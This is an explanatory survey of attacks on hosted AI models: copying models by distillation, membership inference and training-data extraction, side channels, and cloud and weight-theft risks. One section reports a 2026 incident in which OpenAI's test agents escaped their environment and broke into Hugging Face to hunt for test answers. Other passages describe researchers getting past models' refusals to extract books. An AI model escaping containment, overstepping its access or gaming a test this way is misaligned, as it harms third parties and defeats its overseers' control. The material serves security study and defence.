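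Relevant queries matter more when copying an image classifier. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) copied a classifier that identified ten kinds of object with 95.5% accuracy. Queries from a closely related set of photographs gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. For an easier target, a classifier that read house numbers, even random noise gave a copy with over 84% accuracy.

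Truong and colleagues then used no real images. They trained a second network, called a generator, to produce images on which the student's and the target's answers differed as much as possible, while training the student to reduce the difference. Training the generator requires an estimate of how a small change to an image would alter the target's answer. The attacker cannot see inside the target, so the software makes this estimate by changing the image slightly in random directions and querying the target again, which takes many queries. The student copying the house-number model reached 99% of its target's accuracy after 2 million queries, and the one copying the object model reached 92% after 20 million.

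An attack using 20 million queries would cost $20,000–40,000 at the $1–2 per thousand that Orekondy and colleagues quote for image services. That expense makes sense only when suitable images are very hard to get. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) points out that such attacks also assumed access to the target model's full probabilities, which a provider can withhold.

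### Imitating a language model

A general language model has no fixed list of answers, and an imitation of one can sound right while being wrong. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the imitation models' writing competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks their training examples barely covered. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

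Base models did improve, and later attacks on narrow tasks needed very few answers. In *"Yes, My LoRD."*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) copied GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on particular tasks into Llama3-8B, an open model, with fewer than 100 queries per task. They argued that training the copy to predict the target's exact words is poorly suited to copying a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely.

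Their method, locality reinforced distillation (LoRD), imitates that process without asking anyone to rate the answers. For each prompt, the student writes two answers. After a training update based on the target's answer, the software checks which of the two has gained more in probability. It labels that answer $y^+$ and the other $y^-$, then minimises

$$L=-\ln\frac{P_S(y^+\mid x)}{P_S(y^-\mid x)}-\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\ln\frac{P_S(y^{\text{target}}\mid x)}{P_S(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

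The first term trains the student model to favour its better attempt. The second pulls it towards the target model's words, and the clip function limits that pull. If even the better attempt is too poor, the target's answer replaces it.

| Test | Queries | Student before | Predicting the target's words | LoRD | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
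| Finnish to English | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 64 | 62.2% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 64 | 39.1% | 38.1% | 40.8% | 41.4% |

The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation. Most of the gain came from ordinary imitation, and LoRD added between almost nothing and a few points. The student probably already knew some Finnish and learned from the sixteen examples how to produce a translation in the expected form, since so few examples cannot have taught it the language. That would also explain why Liang and colleagues saw only slight improvement from further queries. These results fit the 2023 findings that a few answers can bring out an ability the base model already has but cannot supply a missing one.

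In *JudgeStealer*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) later tested LoRD on copying language models' ability to grade answers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, LoRD matched the target's exact scores less often than plain training on randomly chosen queries did in all eight comparisons. The researchers were promoting their own method, and grading differs from the tasks for which Liang and colleagues designed LoRD, but LoRD's advantage evidently does not extend to every task.

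### Copying a grader

A model that grades answers well is valuable because developers use its scores to train other models. Sun and colleagues had 25 language models answer prompts from two public collections, then asked each target model to score the answers from 1 to 10. Their program started with random examples, then repeatedly selected new ones, queried the target and trained the student model. It favoured prompts that differed from earlier ones, left the student uncertain, or exposed a bias in the student, such as scoring an answer higher after the program had padded it with empty words.

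A set of scores also provides comparisons between answers. If four answers to one prompt score 9, 7, 7 and 3, they yield six pairs, one of them a tie, and a complete ranking. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons derived this way agreed with the targets' direct comparisons 88.7% of the time, so they trained the student to score, compare and rank without buying further answers.

The table gives the best result for each target, with students of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters:

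| Target | Exact score | Within one point | Better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.0% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 73.3% | 87.0% |

These imitations are useful but imprecise. The copy of GPT-5.4 chose a different verdict from the original in more than a fifth of comparisons. Larger student models generally did better. Selecting inputs carefully helped little. On one of the two prompt collections, choosing them at random instead lowered the share of scores within one point of GPT-5.4's from 61.0% to 58.2%, and the share of matching verdicts in comparisons from 78.3% to 74.0%. Orekondy and colleagues had found much the same with unrelated photographs.

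### Reasoning traces and feedback during training

Sun and colleagues also trained students on GPT-5.4's written reasoning as well as its scores. With Llama-3.2-1B as the student, the share of comparisons matching GPT-5.4's rose from 73.6% to 86.2% on one prompt collection and from 75.8% to 88.0% on the other. With Qwen3-1.7B, exact score matches on the first collection fell slightly, from 38.3% to 37.0%. A different model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the explanations that accompanied the comparisons, so the results are not a clean test of GPT-5.4's reasoning. They still suggest that a small student learns more when judgements come with explanations.

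Training on another model's answers also works for general problem-solving. Hugging Face describes how DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into compact Qwen and Llama models by ordinary training on R1's text. Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that developers use a rival's text in an early stage of training, with about a million prompts, and still have much work to do afterwards, including extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, and expects distillation to help most when a model enters a new field where its rivals are far ahead.

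The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better. He also argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance, but his essay includes no measurements of that trend. How much companies rely on distillation depends on economics as much as on technique.

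An attacker can also use the target model to grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, paying for judgements instead of examples. Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest models this way, because the grading is messy and would cost too much at the required scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of something similar, though Lambert judges the number of samples too small to have had much effect. Copying the grader with JudgeStealer would reduce the cost, because the copy runs on the attacker's own machines, but the student would then train on the copy's mistakes as well.

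Laboratories can use a more efficient method, on-policy distillation, with their own models. The student writes an answer and the teacher grades every token, typically by comparing its own probabilities with the student's. This gives the student much more guidance per answer than reinforcement learning, which usually provides one score for the whole attempt. According to the report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, cited by Hugging Face, on-policy distillation produced better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time.

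To build DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek and NVIDIA each trained specialist versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, then used them together as teachers for one student model. This method requires the teachers' probabilities for text that the student has written, so it doesn't work through an API that returns only text. An outsider can still use it with an open model as the teacher.

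### What the student does not inherit

The student never receives the target's weights, and its own weights need not resemble them. Orekondy and colleagues got similar accuracy when they trained one type of image network to copy another.

The student also misses anything the queries did not elicit. Hinton and colleagues trained one student on only 7s and 8s, and it misclassified 47.3% of all test digits. Reducing its bias towards those two answers cut the error rate to 13.2%, but the researchers chose the size of the reduction using the test set, which an attacker would not have. The range of possible prompts for a language model is practically endless, so a rival has to choose which abilities to pay to copy. Liang and colleagues found that students lagged further behind on translation and other tasks that need additional knowledge than on tasks such as summarising.

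The little evidence available shows that a student model can learn some of its teacher's safety behaviour. Liang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to two sets of safety prompts. On one set, an automatic toxicity score for the student's replies fell from 7.92 to 4.87 with ordinary imitation and to 3.55 with LoRD, although LoRD slightly raised the scores for profanity and severe toxicity. The scoring tool detects offensive language, so the results do not show whether the student would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

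These students were also trained on prompts chosen for safety. A rival who collects only coding answers does not train its student on such prompts, and the new training may weaken any safety behaviour the base model already had. Hugging Face describes work by the company Thinking Machines in which training on a new subject erased some of a model's earlier behaviour, and the developers had to restore it by distilling from the older version. Safety behaviour could plausibly be lost in the same way, but this work did not measure that. Even a faithful copy also lacks any filters and account checks that the provider runs around the target model.

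## Recovering training data from a model's answers

A hosted model's answers can also reveal the data its developer trained it on. People often confuse three attacks that exploit this:

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A complete record | Whether the developer trained on it | Shows that someone was a patient, or has a certain disease |
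| Model inversion | The name of a category | What a typical member of the category looks like | Reveals a face, if the category is one person |
| Verbatim extraction | Sometimes only access to the model | The text of the record | Exposes contact details, private messages or copyrighted work |

Leaks of other customers' prompts are a separate problem, and usually come from shared infrastructure.

### Membership inference

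A model often gives more confident answers on its training examples than on new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used this difference to attack models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's services:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains several "shadow models" on parts of it, using the same service.
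2. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, and so can label its answers "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
4. The attacker sends the target the record in question and runs the classifier on the probabilities it returns.

In one test, the target models had been trained on 10,000 purchase records to sort shoppers into 100 types. Half of the records tested came from the training set, so guessing would be right half the time. When the attack labelled a record as part of the training set, it was right 94% of the time for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's (medians across the shopper types, with default settings).

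The attack works best on models that overfit, meaning they fit their training examples too closely. Google's model classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of new ones. A version that sorted shoppers into only two types did nearly as well on new records as on training records, and the attack on it was no better than guessing. Overfitting was not the only cause of leakage, since one of Amazon's models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less.

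An attacker does not need real data to train the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues also trained them on artificial shopping records, which they made by querying Google's model about 156 times per record. 90% of the records that this attack flagged were in the model's training data, though it found only about half of all the training records.

They also attacked a model that Google's service had trained on records of hospital stays in Texas, and about two-thirds of the records they flagged as training data were in the training set. If a training set contains only people with a certain disease, finding someone's record in it reveals that the person has the disease.

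### Why false positives matter most

A two-thirds chance is weak evidence about any one patient, and it would be weaker if fewer than half of the candidates were members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should instead report an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags).

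Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients from a city of a million. An attack that flags half of the patients and 1% of everyone else flags 500 patients and 9,990 other people. An attack that flags 2.2% of the patients and 0.001% of everyone else flags 22 patients and about 10 other people. The second attack finds far fewer patients, but a person it flags is probably a patient.

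Average accuracy hides this difference. A simple attack on a model that recognised ten kinds of object labelled an image as part of the training data if the model's error on it was low. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. On the 1% of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, because some images are easy for a model whether or not it trained on them.

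Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, allows for how difficult each example is. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the example and half without, and records the probability $p$ that each one gives the correct label. The attacker then converts each probability to $\phi=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. The models that trained on the example have one mean and variance, $\mu_{in}$ and $\sigma_{in}^2$, and the others have $\mu_{out}$ and $\sigma_{out}^2$. The attack compares how well the two curves explain the target's own value:

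$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_{in},\sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi;\mu_{out},\sigma_{out}^2)}$$

For example, shadow models might average $\phi=4$ (a probability of about 98%) on a photograph if they trained on it and $\phi=2$ (88%) if they did not, with a variance of 1 in both cases. If the target gives 98%, $\Lambda$ is about 6, which favours membership. If the shadow models had given about 98% in both cases, the same answer would not be evidence for or against membership.

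Carlini and colleagues tested both attacks on two image classifiers:

| Attack and target | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | True-positive rate at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri's attack, 10 categories | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LiRA, 10 categories | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Shokri's attack, 100 categories | 74.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| LiRA, 100 categories | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11.2% |

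LiRA is only slightly better on average but much better at confidently identifying some members of the training set. It used 256 shadow models, which take roughly a day to train at about six minutes each.

### Membership tests on language models

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model is impractical, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes. Researchers have therefore mostly used simpler tests, many of them based on whether the model gives a text unusually high probability.

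Many reported successes at detecting whether a text was in a model's training data are doubtful. Outsiders rarely know exactly what a model trained on, so researchers often treat articles from before a certain date as members of the training set and later ones as non-members. A test can then succeed by using clues to an article's date, such as a mention of a recent event. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) examined a leading test, MIN-K% PROB, and concluded that the test distinguished older articles from newer ones and did not detect membership.

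*SoK* (2024), a review of the field, checked six datasets that researchers had built after a model's release. Using only the words in each text, without querying a model, a simple classifier found strong differences between supposed members and non-members in all six. Moving the cut-off date does not solve the problem. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that an updated version of one popular dataset probably has the same flaw.

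*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons it is hard to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Developers often train on each text only once, among a huge number of others, so it may leave little trace. Texts inside and outside the training data also share many phrases, which makes the two groups harder to distinguish. A test's accuracy therefore means little unless the researchers drew both groups at random from the same source.

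### Model inversion

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated model inversion on a face-recognition model in 2015. Given only a person's name and access to the model's probabilities, their program repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the model's confidence that it showed that person, producing a blurred but recognisable face. They also used a decision tree built from a lifestyle survey to estimate whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on a partner.

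Shokri and colleagues point out that inversion does not recover a training record or show that a particular record was in the training set. The face attack harmed privacy because each category represented one person. For a category such as "cat", the same method would probably produce a composite that matched no real photograph.

The survey attack relies on links between people's answers to different questions. If those links hold generally, an attacker could make the same guess about someone who never took the survey. Leaving a person's record out of the training set would therefore not protect them, and a model that learned no such links would be useless.

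### Verbatim extraction

A language model can reproduce particular passages word for word, even though membership tests do poorly on average. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed this with GPT-2, an open model from OpenAI, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text and looked for passages the model gave suspiciously high probability, compared with measures such as how much a file-compression program could shrink them. OpenAI's researchers helped them check 1,800 candidates against the training data, and 604 were memorised.

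Most of the recovered passages were public material such as news headlines, log files and licences. But 46 contained the names of people outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One passage gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extended the work to ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Their usual method produced almost nothing, because the model's training as a chatbot stopped it from continuing a text. They found an unusual prompt that made it abandon its conversational style and sometimes reproduce training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal details.

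The researchers counted a passage as recovered training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 37 words, matched a large collection of web text. News articles written after that text was collected shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from quotations, and the researchers doubled that length to set a safe threshold. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

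### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model a book's opening words, asked it to continue the text exactly, and kept asking for more if it complied. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their refusals.

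The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

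Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and none could continue even its opening.

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter.

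Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They report that, when given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words.

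The long passages are better evidence than the percentages, which count any match of five or more words across 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls this measure invalid because such short matches can be coincidence and the summaries may reveal some of the book's wording. Cooper, who also worked on the study of whole books, accepts the long passages as genuine.

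Liu and colleagues' figures support much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one novelist and tested on others, 76.6% of the counted words came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from passages of 50 words or more. Some books were exceptions, such as *Coraline*, 68.9% of which GPT-4o reproduced in these longer passages. The researchers also report that chance matches were well below their results in two checks against unrelated books. But to find out how much the summaries reveal, they would need to repeat the experiment with a book too recent for the models to have trained on.

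In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reproduces a short stretch of text it has not memorised. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data and for about 1.8% of comparable passages that it could not have memorised. Predictable wording could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the matches on training passages.

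Ordinary prompts draw out much less training text than prompts taken from training documents. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models. With ordinary sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. With the openings of training documents, the figure was 0.14–0.52%. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did from document openings, but most of it was licences, code and templates that appeared many times in the training data.

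### Defences and the attacks they address

Removing duplicates from the training data helps defend against verbatim extraction, because models memorise repeated text more readily. In a group of web links that Carlini and colleagues studied, the largest GPT-2 model reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times in the training data. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents, but this didn't remove the repeated links because they were all within a single document.

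The benefit of removing duplicates from training data can be small. Nasr and colleagues extracted about 1.28 million distinct 50-token sequences from the ordinary version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and about 1.31 million from the version trained on data with duplicates removed.

Output filters also address verbatim extraction by checking answers for protected text before the customer sees them. Google's filter sometimes returned blank answers during the book experiments, but Ahmed and colleagues largely avoided this by changing their settings and wording. A filter leaves the memorised text in the weights, so it offers no protection if someone steals the weights. It also doesn't stop membership inference, which needs only the model's probabilities.

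Differential privacy addresses membership inference directly, by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure $T$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[T(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[T(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually provide this protection by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

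Under $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy, a membership test's true-positive rate cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% and $\delta$ is negligible, $\varepsilon=1$ limits the true-positive rate to 0.27%. With $\varepsilon=8$, the limit is above 100%, so this formula provides no guarantee, although actual attacks might still fail.

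Differential privacy makes models less accurate. Shokri and colleagues warn that the drop may be significant when $\varepsilon$ is small. Carlini and colleagues explain that private training takes longer and tends to miss rare patterns. A model has to learn these patterns from only a few examples, and differential privacy limits what it can learn from each one.

Differential privacy is a less complete defence against verbatim extraction. Liu, Evans and Xiong point out that it limits how much training on a record raises the chance of a leak, but not the chance itself. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, training on a phone number can raise an attacker's chance of guessing it from one in a million to at most about 2.7 in a million. But for a famous passage that the attacker already had a 10% chance of obtaining, the limit is 23%. The guarantee also weakens if the same information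 appears in several records, as contact details on the web often do.

Liu, Evans and Xiong therefore propose measuring the difficulty of extraction directly. A service meets their standard at level $b$ if an attacker would need at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of a given length. At $b=20$, that is about a million queries. Some memorised text is far harder to obtain. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token book passage could show signs of memorisation in Llama 3.1 70B even if the model would produce it less than once in $10^{21}$ attempts.

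## Stealing prompts and weights through the cloud infrastructure

Attackers can also target the computers and networks that run a model instead of relying on its answers. Customers' prompts can leak through response times, message sizes and uncleared memory. To steal the weights, an attacker usually needs a software flaw, a stolen credential or insider access.

### Shared prompt caches

A language model must process the whole prompt before it generates any output. Many prompts start with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, so providers often cache the results and reuse them for later prompts with the same beginning. Replies to those later prompts start sooner. If all customers share one cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt, measure how long the first token takes, and learn whether someone else recently sent a prompt that begins the same way.

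*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. A victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, sometimes repeatedly. An attacker account then sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it, and the researchers timed the reply. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for new random prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

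"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" found prompt caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between all customers for at least one model. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure shared one for an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, and Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate did so for versions of Meta's Llama. Anthropic, for Claude 3 Haiku, and OpenAI, for GPT-4o mini, shared caches only within a customer's organisation.

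A single timing is usually weak evidence. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, single timings scored between 0.70 and 0.90 at six of the seven providers. The seventh, Replicate, scored 1, which the researchers calculated from the server's own measurement of the delay. An attacker can't simply repeat the test, because the first guess puts the text into the cache. The guess must also match the opening of the victim's prompt word for word. The leak is therefore more useful for checking a suspicion, such as that a rival uses a particular system prompt, than for reading unknown text.

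Caching also let the researchers infer that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without looking at later ones, a design choice OpenAI had not published. A cache can reuse the start of a prompt only if the model works this way.

The fix is to give each organisation its own cache, though this means repeating some processing. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

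### The size and timing of encrypted replies

Chat services encrypt their replies, but encryption does not hide a message's length. Most services send a reply in small pieces as the model generates it. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network can therefore record the size and arrival time of each piece.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) studied services that sent one token at a time, so that each message's size revealed the token's length. The reply "You should see a doctor" would appear as the lengths 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7, counting the spaces. Many sentences fit those lengths, but chat assistants favour certain phrases, so the researchers trained a language model to guess the most likely text. It accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%. OpenAI and the network company Cloudflare responded by adding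 padding to hide the lengths.

Microsoft researchers showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that grouping several tokens into each message does not remove the problem. Their program used the sequence of message sizes and the time between messages to detect conversations about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. In tests on 28 models from major providers, it often scored above 98% at separating these conversations from unrelated ones.

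An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic needs very few false alarms, so the researchers also estimated how the program would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For many of the models, it could find 5–20% of the target conversations without flagging any others. The program could not read the conversations, but a government looking for people who ask about a banned subject might need only the topic.

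The researchers tried adding random padding, grouping tokens and sending dummy messages. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. By the time Microsoft published the work in November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced protections.

### Uncleared graphics memory

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain a small, fast working memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, reported that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. To test a GPU, the researchers had one program fill the memory with known values and another look for them.

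They then used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's replies. On an AMD card, a 7-billion-parameter model left behind about 181 megabytes of data per query, enough to reconstruct the reply accurately. The attacker needed permission to run a program on the same GPU, which another customer sharing it might have.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it in the Nvidia GPUs they tested. Large AI services mostly used Nvidia's chips, which limited the danger to them, although earlier research had found similar leaks in Nvidia products. The fix is to clear the memory between programs. Apple fixed its newer chips but initially left some older ones exposed, and AMD offered the protection as a setting that administrators had to turn on.

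### Flaws between tenants

Some services let customers upload their own models. Certain model files can contain code that runs as soon as a computer loads them, so these services routinely run strangers' code on machines close to other customers' data.

In 2024, the security company Wiz found serious flaws in three such services:

- **Hugging Face.** Wiz uploaded a model that ran its own commands when the company's servers loaded it. A weakness in the cloud settings then gave the researchers the server's credentials, with which they could have reached other customers' private models.
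- **Replicate.** From inside a model they had uploaded, the researchers reached a queue that carried many customers' requests. They could have read other customers' prompts and changed the answers.
- **SAP AI Core.** Wiz started an ordinary training job, got around its network restrictions, and gained administrator control of the cluster. This exposed customers' files and their credentials for other cloud services.

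The companies fixed the flaws before Wiz published them. These were demonstrations, and the researchers did not steal customers' models.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a related flaw in Google's Vertex AI later that year. If a company downloaded and deployed a poisoned model, an attacker could use it to steal the company's other fine-tuned models from the same project, but not other customers' models. Google fixed the flaw.

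In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's software for running customers' programs on its GPUs. A customer could use the flaw to break out of a container, which isolates one program from others, and take over the whole machine. Many AI clouds used this software and were vulnerable until they installed Nvidia's update.

Providers usually strengthen isolation by giving each customer a separate virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, instead of only a container. They can also separate the networks, give each job only the credentials it needs, and reserve whole physical machines for customers with sensitive workloads. Reserving a machine also removes many of the side channels, but it costs more because the machine may be partly idle.

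### What the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion took

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face through its system for processing customers' datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped from their test environment and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

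The agents found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, then uploaded specially made datasets. Hugging Face's servers first disclosed secrets while processing these files, and later ran the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator access across several clusters.

OpenAI's technical report lists what they took:

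- four private code repositories;
- credentials for Hugging Face's working systems, including its cloud accounts and internal messaging;
- limited internal data;
- private files from security tests, one of them 731 megabytes.

The list does not include model weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign that the attacker had altered public models. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, apparently related to the tests, and some records of search queries.

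The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, along with tokens for the services that store its secrets and control access. OpenAI reports no effect on customers' data. It moved the weights of the model family responsible into restricted storage and started changing their encryption keys.

The agents were searching for test answers, but someone trying to steal private models from Hugging Face would have sought much the same access. Detection was also slow. OpenAI's monitoring picked up suspicious network scanning on 27 June, and staff decided to let the test continue. The company connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

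### Credentials and insiders

Stolen credentials are useful because the thief looks like a legitimate user. Some criminals use them only to resell access to the models. A hosting company can secure its own passwords and still be vulnerable if customers post theirs in public code or datasets, as the 14 Hugging Face users did. Making credentials expire quickly and restricting what each one can do both limit the damage.

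Insiders already have valid credentials. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). The documents described the chips and supercomputers Google uses to train models, so this was not weight theft. US prosecutors alleged that Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This made the files harder to trace to their source.

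A jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). On 1 September 2026, a judge sentenced him to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

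### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights groups its 38 routes of attack into nine categories. They include running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, getting physical access, tampering with suppliers' products and recruiting insiders. The report also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
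|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | A leading state agency's routine operation | 100 people, up to $10 million and a year |
| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years |

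RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people who can access the weights, and restrict the software through which employees use them. Employees can often do research by sending requests to a model, without copying the weights.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 on its scale, and that doing so would require help from governments' security agencies. Companies' later statements mostly describe goals. Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends levels from that scale for future models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections for Claude Opus 4 should stop criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but did not cover the most sophisticated states or insiders. This is roughly level 3 with weaker protection against insiders. Neither statement shows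 that the company has reached level 4.

In the 2026 incident, a group of agents that no human was directing compromised OpenAI's research cluster, so the cluster probably could not have withstood a level 4 attacker. But the agents started inside OpenAI's network, which an outsider would first have to enter, and the company has since tightened its controls.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most secrets, and providers can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. A file of $S$ bytes takes

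$$t=\frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds to leave at $r$ bits per second. The table shows the result for one terabyte of weights and for three:

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 28 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 278 days |

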